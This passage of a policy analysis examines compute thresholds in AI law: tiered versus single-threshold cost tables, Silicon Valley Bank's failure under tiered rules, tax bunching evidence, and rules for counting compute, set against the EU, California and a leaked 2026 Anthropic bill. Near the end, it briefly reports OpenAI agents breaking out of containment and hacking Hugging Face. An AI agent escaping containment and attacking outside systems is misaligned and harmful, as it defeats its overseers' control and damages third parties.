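A regulator's ability to hire depends on its pay, recruitment process and nationality rules as well as its budget. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. Recruitment takes months, and staff must be EU citizens. The office's budget was €46.5 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million and can hire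 people of nearly any nationality, had about 250 staff by August 2025, even though it had no equivalent law to enforce.

California has spread the work among existing bodies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblowers' reports, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Staffing figures comparable to the AI Office's aren't readily available for these bodies, but their task is much smaller because California mostly requires companies to publish information and doesn't ask officials to judge models.

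### Three designs on the same counts

Kumar and Manning's medians let us compare designs on the same set of models. Suppose light duties cost 1 unit per model and heavy duties cost 10, including both the developer's and the regulator's work. The total covers every model released by the given date, as if the rules had applied from the start.

| Design | Bill by end of 2026 | Bill by end of 2028 | Models between 10^25 and 10^26 in 2028 |
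|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy duties from 10^25 | 770 | 1,650 | All 84 reported and tested |
| Heavy duties from 10^26 only | 240 | 810 | All 84 unseen |
| Light duties from 10^25, heavy from 10^26 | 293 | 894 | All 84 reported, none tested |

For 2028, the tiered design costs 84 × 1 + 81 × 10 = 894 units. This is about 10% more than a single threshold at 10^26, and the regulator learns of another 84 models. Applying heavy duties from 10^25 costs 756 units more than the tiered design, all of it for testing and protecting the same 84 models. At €100,000 per unit, which would put heavy duties close to The Future Society's estimate, learning of the 84 models costs €8.4 million and applying heavy duties to them costs another €75.6 million. Whether either expense is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents, as in the break-even condition. The table leaves out the fixed cost of running the extra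 tier.

Epoch AI gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its 2025 list, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 operations. A law with its only threshold there would have missed well-known models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about as many as Tern. Most were among the best models of their time. None of the three designs would cover a model below 10^25, however dangerous.

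As models grow, tiers save less compared with imposing heavy duties on every model above 10^25. At the end of 2026, about 31% of those models are also above 10^26, and the tiered design cuts the cost by 62%. By the end of 2028, the share is 49% and the saving is 46%. If neither threshold moved, nearly every new model would eventually have the heavy duties, and the lower tier would save very little.

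The result also depends on how much the light duties require. In The Future Society's figures for 10^25, documentation and quality management make up 37% of the cost. If the lower tier required both in full, light duties would cost 3.7 units instead of 1, the tiered design would cost about 1,120 units, and the saving in 2028 would fall to about a third. But a short notification might cost much less than 1 unit.

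A low threshold can also make cheap duties expensive in total. The EU's lower line is at 10^23, and in May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above it. Of these, 33 were above 10^25, and the other 291 would have only light duties. At one unit per model for light duties and ten for the heavier ones, the lower level would cost 291 units and the upper level 330, so light duties would make up almost half of the total. In practice the lower level costs less, because some of the models aren't on the EU market and open-source ones have fewer duties.

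Uncertainty about the number of models affects the cost estimates more than any of these adjustments. Across Kumar and Manning's ranges for the number of models in 2028, heavy duties from 10^25 would cost 1,030 to 3,060 units, and the tiered design about 510 to 1,640. A government that chose the tiered design could still face costs as high as it had expected from the more expensive design.

Transformer's case for a single threshold assumes that the threshold rises slowly over time, so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply. That would keep costs low. If the threshold stays at 10^26, however, Kumar and Manning's median cost estimate more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

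### What each extra line adds

A law needs rules for counting compute whether it sets one threshold or several, and a second threshold on the same scale can reuse them. A threshold adds more work when it depends on a new concept. For the EU's lower threshold, the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects disputes and litigation over which models are general enough, because officials must decide case by case.

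Compute has to be measured more carefully near each threshold. A developer can use its own records, but a regulator looking for unreported models must often estimate compute from the outside. Epoch AI tested a method that infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, had used 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. With more thresholds, officials would have to ask developers for records more often.

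Disputes over classification also take up staff time. Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that attempts to rebut the EU's 10^25 presumption could become common. Of about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, only about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest. Providers of the other 33 could all make a reasonable case for rebuttal, and the Commission would have to assess the evidence each time. Raising the threshold would prevent many of these disputes, while a tier of lighter duties would give providers less reason to start them.

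Each threshold also needs guidance on which models it covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the AI Office will divide its scarce resources among questions like these. Small developers also have to read the guidance, even if only to find out that a duty doesn't apply to them.

Thresholds that differ between jurisdictions add to compliance costs. Halden would have the full duties for Tern 2 in the EU but only the basic ones in California. If a fault in Tern 2 caused a death and counted as a reportable incident in every jurisdiction, Halden would normally have 15 days to report it in California, 72 hours in New York and 10 days under the EU's code of practice.

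Costs depend more on the number of different thresholds across all laws than on the number in any one law. Thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 now divide models into four groups across the EU and the states. If New York replaced its threshold with two at 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, there would be six groups. If it chose 10^25 and 10^26 instead, there would still be four. A legislature that wants a second tier can therefore keep costs down by using a threshold that developers already have to track.

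### Evidence from American banks

American bank regulation has used tiers for longer than AI law has. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, an approach it called tailoring.

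| Category | Which banks |
|---|---|
| I | Banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion on one of several other measures of risk |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets |

Category I banks face the strictest rules on capital, liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) and stress tests, and Category IV banks face the lightest. Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later, which put it in Category IV. In March 2023 its depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

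Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, published in April 2023. The reviewers blamed the bank's managers first, but they also found that tailoring had lowered standards, made the rules more complex and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. They calculated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have warned supervisors. The new rules also gave growing banks time to adjust, so the Federal Reserve would not have run its first stress test of the bank until 2024, a year after it failed.

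Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who had overseen the 2019 changes, disputed the review's account of them, and Fed governor Michelle Bowman instead blamed poor management and weak supervision. There is good evidence for their view. Supervisors already had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, but hadn't made it fix them. The stress tests of the time mostly assumed falling interest rates, but rising rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank. Most of its losses were on bonds that neither the old nor the new rules counted against its capital. Even Barr's review said stricter rules might not have saved the bank.

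Barr argued that the duties in the bank's tier were too light and started too late, while his critics argued that supervisors failed to use the powers they had. Both accounts suggest that the number of tiers was not the main problem, so adding a fifth would not have solved it. Similarly, a government with 40 AI supervisors might gain more from acting on the reports it already receives than from dividing models into finer groups.

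The categories also missed the risk that mattered. They used several measures besides size, but not the share of deposits above the government insurance limit. That share was over 90% at Silicon Valley Bank, and uninsured depositors had the most reason to withdraw their money quickly. An AI law with several compute thresholds could likewise miss the risk that matters.

The comparison is limited, though, because a bank's assets show fairly directly how much damage its failure could do, while training compute is a much rougher guide to the harm a model might cause. Banks also report audited figures every quarter, so supervisors can watch them approach a threshold, whereas an AI developer can go from a small model to one above 10^26 in a single training run. Adjustment periods like Silicon Valley Bank's would therefore be riskier in AI law, at least for duties such as security that need to be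 in place before training starts.

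## How do developers respond to a threshold, and do more tiers reduce avoidance?

When heavier duties start at a threshold, a developer that would have trained a model slightly above it can save money by stopping slightly below. Economists call this bunching and have found it among firms and taxpayers, but nobody appears to have shown it at a compute threshold. Splitting one large jump in duties into several smaller ones should make each developer hold back less, though it gives more developers a reason to hold back. Extra tiers do less about other kinds of avoidance, such as building on another company's model, which need rules on which operations count and who is responsible for the result.

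### Why a jump in duties leads developers to hold back

Suppose duties costing $1 million per model start at 10^25 operations, and Halden is planning a model of 1.1 × 10^25. Using a tenth less training data would bring the model down to 9.9 × 10^24. The model would be very slightly worse, but Halden would save the whole $1 million. A developer planning a model of 5 × 10^25 would have to give up four-fifths of its compute for the same saving, so it would probably accept the duties.

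Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it makes total cost jump, and a kink if crossing it only raises the cost of each additional unit. Many income taxes have kinks, because each higher rate applies only to income above its threshold. Most AI laws create notches, because the duty to evaluate a model applies in full once the model crosses the threshold.

Heim and Koessler consider training compute fairly hard to circumvent because, with the same methods, a developer that uses less of it gets a less capable and less risky model. But cutting compute by a tenth to stay below a threshold hardly changes the risk, and the regulator loses all the testing, security and incident reports that the law would have required.

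### French firms and Pakistani taxpayers

Some of the clearest evidence comes from France, where a firm takes on many new duties when it reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes more expensive.

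Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with their main results based on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls steadily with size, in a regular pattern, so they could estimate how many firms of each size France would have had without the rules that start at 50 employees. They found too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and too few firms just above. Beyond this gap the regular pattern resumed at a lower level, which suggests that the rules also made larger firms smaller than they would otherwise have been.

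Garicano and colleagues used the cluster and the gap to estimate the fixed cost of reaching 50 employees, and the lower level to estimate the cost that grows with each worker. The per-worker cost mattered more and was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those totals depend heavily on the French labour market and have little bearing on AI. The cluster at 49 is more relevant, particularly to the revenue conditions in American AI laws. A company approaching $500 million in revenue could delay a large contract from December to January. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by adding up three years of revenue.

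Pakistan's income tax rate for self-employed people rose from 0 to 25% in thirteen steps, and each rate applied to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one more rupee added 7,500 rupees to the tax owed. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) examined every personal tax return for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Even with thirteen thresholds, self-employed people clustered below each one, and the clusters were larger where the rate jumped further.

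Taxpayers just above a threshold could have worked less and kept more money after tax, but 50 to 80% of self-employed people in this position stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. Kleven and Waseem think that many of them misunderstood the tax or weren't aware of it, and calculate that bunching among the self-employed would otherwise have been two to five times as large. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which includes a later version of the research, found that these mistakes slowly became less common. AI developers would probably make fewer of them, because they plan large training runs well in advance and can pay for legal advice.

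In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule without jumps. The clusters at the old thresholds disappeared, and the new, gradual increases in tax produced little or no bunching. This is good evidence that the jumps had caused the clusters. It also suggests that AI duties would cause less avoidance if they grew smoothly with compute. A regulator could scale fees this way, but it must either require an incident report or not, so a series of small steps may be the nearest practical equivalent.

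Pakistan also taxed people more heavily if more than half of their income came from self-employment, and taxpayers clustered on the lower-tax side of that threshold too. Executive Order 14110's test of whether a model was trained "primarily" on biological data gave developers a similar reason to adjust their mix of training data.

### Has anyone seen bunching at a compute threshold?

No published study appears to have measured bunching below a compute threshold, and it would be hard to detect with so few models. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. If there were about 40 models for each factor of ten in compute, about four would fall within 20% below the threshold without any bunching. Chance alone would put eight or more there about one time in twenty, so even twice the expected number would be weak evidence of bunching.

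Outside estimates of compute are often off by a factor of two, which would also blur any cluster. Garicano and colleagues calculated that large enough errors in measuring firm size would make even the effect of the French rules almost invisible on a chart.

Developers may also plan training runs around round numbers such as 10^25, so a cluster of models there might not be a response to the threshold. Kleven and Waseem had the same problem in Pakistan, where almost 60% of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands. They solved it by comparing the clusters at tax thresholds with those at similar round numbers where the tax did not change. A study of AI models could compare 10^25 with 10^24, where neither the EU nor the American states have a threshold. If growth matches Kumar and Manning's forecast and developers disclose their figures, there might be enough models for a proper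 test by the end of 2028.

### Splitting one jump into several

A simple model illustrates how the number of tiers affects bunching. Suppose every developer has a preferred size for its model. Training a smaller one costs it (a/2)d², where d is the shortfall in powers of ten and a determines how fast the cost grows. Crossing the threshold costs K. A developer whose preferred size is a distance d above the threshold will hold back if (a/2)d² is less than K, or in other words if d is less than

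w = √(2K/a).

Let K be $1 million and a be $8 million, so that using a tenth of the compute it prefers would cost a developer $4 million. Then w is 0.5, and developers that would prefer a model between 10^25 and about 3.2 × 10^25 stop at 10^25. Tern, at 3.6 × 10^25, is just above this range. Stopping at 10^25 would cost Halden about $1.24 million, so it crosses the threshold and pays for the duties.

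Now suppose legislators split the duties into n equal jumps, each costing K/n, at thresholds more than w apart. The zone above each threshold narrows to

√(2K/(na)) = w/√n.

There are n zones, so their combined width is n × w/√n, or w√n. To find the total loss from training smaller models, suppose that preferred sizes are evenly spread, with f developers per power of ten. Adding up (a/2)d² across the zone above a single threshold gives fKw/3. With n jumps, the total is

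n × f × (K/n) × (w/√n)/3 = fKw/(3√n).

With n jumps instead of one, the combined width of the zones grows by a factor of √n, and the total loss falls by the same factor. The table compares one jump with four, assuming 40 developers per power of ten.

| | One jump of $1 million | Four jumps of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each zone, in powers of ten | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Combined width of the zones | 0.5 | 1.0 |
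| Developers that hold back | 20 | 40 |
| Largest cut in a model's training compute | 68% | 44% |
| Total loss from training smaller models | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Total cost of the duties avoided | $20 million | $10 million |

With four thresholds instead of one, twice as many developers hold back, but by half as much on average. Halving a shortfall cuts the resulting loss to a quarter, so the total loss halves. The regulator also benefits, because a developer that stops below the third of four thresholds still has half of the duties, whereas one that stops below a single threshold has none.

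These results depend on the jumps in cost being equal. If a light tier accounts for only a tenth of the total cost, the heavy tier still adds $900,000, and the total loss falls by only about 12%. A law that required a short notification at 10^24 and everything else at 10^25 would therefore have nearly as much bunching as a law with one threshold.

The assumption of evenly spread sizes also favours tiers, since there are many more small models than large ones. Suppose there are 150 developers per power of ten below 10^25 and 40 above, roughly in line with Epoch AI's counts. With a single jump at 10^25, 20 developers would hold back, and the total loss would be $6.7 million. If that jump were split into four equal ones at 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, 95 would hold back, and the total loss would be $7.9 million. Legislators can reduce bunching by spreading heavy duties over several thresholds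 for large models, but they may increase it if they move some of those duties down to small ones.

A leading company has much more to lose from a weaker model. Suppose that training a model a tenth of its preferred size would cost it $1 billion. Duties of $1 million would then make it stay below the threshold only if its preferred size were no more than about 7% above it. But if crossing the threshold cost $100 million, perhaps by delaying a release, the company would stay below it even if its preferred size were up to about twice the threshold. Extra tiers are therefore of little use for dividing up the largest developers' paperwork, but more useful for dividing up restrictions on what they can do with a model.

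Portugal can be roughly compared with France because its labour rules have several size thresholds. Garicano and colleagues note that Portuguese data show no clear cluster like the French one, which is what the simple model would predict. But they also cite work by Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro that attributes substantial productivity losses to the Portuguese rules. Having several thresholds may have made avoidance harder to see without greatly reducing the losses it causes.

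### Which operations count

Some developers may try to avoid the duties without accepting a weaker model by splitting the work into several parts, building on an existing model, or moving to a place with lighter rules. Extra tiers do little to prevent this if the method can take a developer below every threshold at once. The main protection is a careful definition of what counts toward the thresholds.

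The EU guards against splitting by counting compute cumulatively. From the start of the main pretraining run, the European Commission treats all further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Halden couldn't restart the count by dividing training into stages or hiring a contractor for the last one. If it combined the parameters of several models, it would have to include the compute used to train them all. It would also have to document the assumptions behind its estimate, which would make it harder to choose a convenient figure within the 30% margin of error.

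The count leaves out some computation that contributes indirectly. If a new model learns from an existing "parent" model, the provider need not count the compute used to create the parent, even if it trained both. It can also leave out auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission says these exclusions may change as technology develops. It can also designate a model below 10^25 if the total badly understates what the model can do.

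Having two tiers has also led the EU to count compute in two ways. For the lower threshold, 10^23, the Commission counts only operations that directly update a model's parameters. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk but not towards the lower one. This spares small developers some work, but a developer approaching the upper threshold has to calculate a second total.

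Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, go further and propose adjusting the count for methods that save compute. When a developer reuses an existing model, regulators would allow for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might count as 2 × 10^25. In practice, this would create a second threshold at 10^24 for models that build on others. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments with other purposes. A tenfold allowance seems too uncertain a basis for imposing expensive duties, but regulators could reasonably use it to decide who has to notify them.

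They also recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because they find a clear improvement in performance at about 14%. Heim and Koessler object that re-measuring every fine-tuned version is impractical. That is a good reason not to make the original developer track everyone else's fine-tuning, but a weaker reason to ignore the developer's own, because the developer already has those records.

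### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model can become a provider with duties of its own. For Tern, this normally happens when the modification uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a third of Tern's total. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company that modifies Tern could therefore face a lower limit if Halden keeps Tern's total secret.

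If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider must document only its own changes and data. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the heavier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

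The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. This can produce odd results, such as a company that spends 1.1 × 10^25 operations modifying Tern having no duties as a provider, while one that uses the same amount to train a new and probably weaker model has all of them. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, but expects the rule to matter more in future.

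California's SB 1047 would have used a fixed figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the bill distinguished a new "covered model" from a "covered model derivative". A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The table assumes that the larger models also met the bill's cost tests.

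| Training compute of the original model | EU: modifier becomes a provider above | SB 1047: result becomes a new covered model from |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 (Tern) | 1.2 × 10^25 | No separate line, because the bill did not cover the original |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

SB 1047's rule is much stricter for the largest models. A modification of 3 × 10^25 operations is only 6% of the original model's compute in the last row, but it is three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a complete model has systemic risk. A law could combine the two rules by applying whichever limit is lower.

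Both rules would still miss important modifications that use little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three families of models fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original compute, and note that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks. Regulators would need a capability test to find the dangerous cases, because a limit low enough to catch them all would also catch a lot of ordinary customisation.

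A developer that wants European customers cannot avoid the EU's rules by moving abroad, since the rules apply wherever a provider is based. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company becomes the provider. A developer can avoid the duties by leaving the EU market entirely, but it will first compare its sales there with the total cost of complying. Adding tiers does not change that total for a model above the highest threshold.

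### Reporting below the main threshold

A reporting duty below the main threshold makes avoidance easier to detect. The EU requires documentation for models above 10^23 operations, including their training compute, so officials who suspect that Halden deliberately stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 can ask for its records. California has no such duty, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations need not leave any official record there.

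The EU's lower tier is less useful than it could be, because providers hand over documentation only on request and many open-source models are exempt. If developers filed a short annual report listing the name and training compute of each model, officials could see whether models were clustering below 10^25 FLOP. The report would take developers very little work and would add only a small jump in obligations at the lower threshold.

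*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) proposes a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from long reasoning, since such reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27. The paper proposes this instead of counting the computation used for answers, which would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer used it. Developers now train most leading models to benefit from long reasoning, so in practice this would be close to a general threshold at 10^24. That would be reasonable for reporting but expensive for the full duties.

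### SB 27's exemption for smaller models

California's SB 27 would make companies wait before using a new model for research, but would exempt models below 10^25. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably improving fast enough that, with a wait of several months, a new model below the threshold would outperform the older, larger models a company could still use. The company could then avoid the wait by automating its research with the smaller model. They worry that companies might avoid the bill's cap on research computing in the same way, and recommend removing or revising the exemption.

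A lower tier would help only for a while. If legislators extended the waiting period to models above 10^24 FLOP, companies would have to use weaker models to avoid it. But legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, and each time it would cover more of the small models that companies use for routine jobs such as sorting data. If the lower tier required only reports, officials could see that a company was relying on smaller models but could not stop it.

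A better solution would build on the company test already in the bill. Once a developer has met the spending condition and trained one model above 10^25, the waiting period could apply to any new model that is better at research than the models the developer is already allowed to use, regardless of training compute. Officials would need reliable tests of research ability, which a developer might try to manipulate, but the rule would cover small models that are better at research and exempt the rest. Legislators would also need to count research with smaller models towards the $1 billion spending condition. Otherwise, a developer could escape the limits by shifting enough of its research to those models.

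Neither a lower tier nor this change would deal with outsourcing. Lifland and colleagues point out that start-ups could use a large developer's newest models for research without waiting, and that the work would not count towards the developer's cap. Their main concern is that the developer would then obtain the results. The EU attributes work done on a provider's behalf to the provider. This approach would cover start-ups under contract, but not those that did the research independently and sold the results later.

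## What happens to one line, or several, as training becomes more efficient?

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. With a single threshold at 10^26, the developer of a model with that capability would then have no duties, whereas with tiers ten times apart the model would drop one tier. Cheaper computation also brings more developers over every threshold. Both designs therefore need regular updating, and two thresholds may have to move in opposite directions.

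### How fast a capability falls through the tiers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the sixfold figure. It places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs, it looks at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family came mainly from compute. On average, a model's capability score rose by 0.168 each time its training compute was multiplied by e (about 2.7).

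Ho and colleagues then estimated that better methods alone raised the scores of leading models by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The leading models' scores actually rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement. This fits a recent statement by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities.

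The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The newest of the three families, Llama 3.1, gives a rate of about 20-fold by itself, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold. Their data also end in 2025, and the figures on prediction error from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham suggest that progress may have sped up since then.

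If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability takes ln(r)/ln(g) years to fall from one threshold to the next, where r is the ratio of the higher threshold to the lower. The table applies this formula to thresholds ten times apart.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time to fall one tier | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10^26 today |
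|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | 13 months | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Halden used 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train Tern 2. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the legal position of other developers who keep training models exactly as capable would change as follows.

| When the developer trains the model | Compute needed | California's single threshold | The EU's two thresholds |
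|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.08 × 10^26 | Covered | Upper level |
| In one year | 1.8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Upper level |
| In two years | 3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Lower level |
| In four years | 8.3 × 10^22 | Not covered | Normally below both |

The EU's rules cover these models for nearly four years, partly because the EU has two thresholds and partly because both are lower than California's. A single threshold at 10^23 would cover them for just as long, but the same duties would then apply to every model above it.

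A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time, and whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because that ability is usually no less dangerous when it takes a tenth of the compute. Some abilities do become less dangerous, though. For example, if software companies have already used stronger models to find and fix their security flaws, a weaker model that finds the same flaws is less of a threat than it once was. If legislators want to identify the most advanced models of the day, as the EU does at its upper level, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs.

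### Cheaper computation

Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, and that cost will fall as chips improve. If it halves in two years, more developers could afford to cross any given threshold, but more efficient training methods would give them less need to. With methods 36 times as efficient, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.8 × 10^24 and, at the halved price, cost about $1 million.

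A developer that wants to keep up with its rivals will probably spend the savings on a more capable model. If Halden spent $25 million on chip time again two years from now, it could buy 7.2 × 10^25 operations, twice as many as Tern took. That would still be below California's threshold, but training an equally capable model with today's methods would take about 2.6 × 10^27 operations, five times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run.

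Meanwhile, the leading companies will train larger models, so Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 to more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. A threshold at 10^26 could therefore cover many more models each year while missing a growing number of those legislators meant it to cover.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

There is already evidence of this problem. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

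SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so these models would normally fall below its threshold. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires a report on release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a smaller model without one, even if it was among the best in the world. A developer with equally good methods that never trained a model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the act.

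A law with light duties from 10^25 and heavy ones from 10^26 would do only a little better. Officials would know about any of these models above 10^25, but nobody would have to test or protect them. Sparing models between the two thresholds from the heavy duties saves money, but that saving is harder to defend if some of them are at the frontier. The EU avoids this problem for now because its heavy duties start at 10^25.

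Kaplan's disclosure covers only one company and leaves out which models were below 10^26 and by how much. Still, it is strong evidence against relying on 10^26 alone to find frontier models.

BackslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Halden's 16,000 chips need about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, 1,600 chips could train an equally capable model in 146 days after about 15 months of progress, and 16 chips could do so after just under four years. MIRI's draft treaty would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored, so the treaty depends heavily on its ban on research into better training methods.

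That calculation probably exaggerates the danger from small clusters, because some methods help only large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. He supposes, for illustration, that it makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Sixteen chips might therefore gain much less from the same discoveries than 16,000 would.

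### The dispute over 10^25

Two months before Kaplan's disclosure, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, which the draft would override.

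As Hashim (2026) describes it in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic's draft bill would have outside evaluators assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he praises its provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

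David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on October 17 that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said on November 30 that 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small developers.

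Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer a large training run for a leading company. At Heim and Koessler's rate, the chip time costs about $7 million, which a start-up with venture capital can afford. But his comparison with 10^27 is misleading if some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, because those models used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. The threshold also seems far from covering "most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning forecast about 165 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, and one company often makes several of them.

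Anthropic's public response dealt mainly with critics who thought the draft too weak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on overriding state laws and was open to discussing how hard it should be to block a model. The threshold he defended was the level of risk the draft addresses, not the amount of compute, and Anthropic had taken it from California law.

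The level of harm that triggers a law's reporting requirement can matter as much as its compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Changing the number of compute thresholds would not fix a law that covers the right developers but sets this level of harm too high.

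A second compute threshold would answer part of Sacks's objection. If the draft's heavier duties started at 10^26, Halden would have only light duties for Tern. But Anthropic would also have only light duties for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Starting the heavier duties at 10^27 would exempt even more of the leading models from them.

A company-size condition would work better. SB 27 combines a threshold of 10^25 with $1 billion a year in spending on frontier research and development. A leading company is likely to meet the spending condition even if efficient methods keep each training run fairly small, because it also pays for staff, experiments and other models. Halden would be exempt from the heavier duties. To reduce the risk from small companies with dangerous models, the law could still require every developer above 10^25 to notify the regulator and report serious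 incidents.

This compromise would probably satisfy Sacks's stated concern about start-ups, at least until inflation and growth brought more of them above $1 billion. It would not address critics' objections to self-certified evaluators or the need to go to court.

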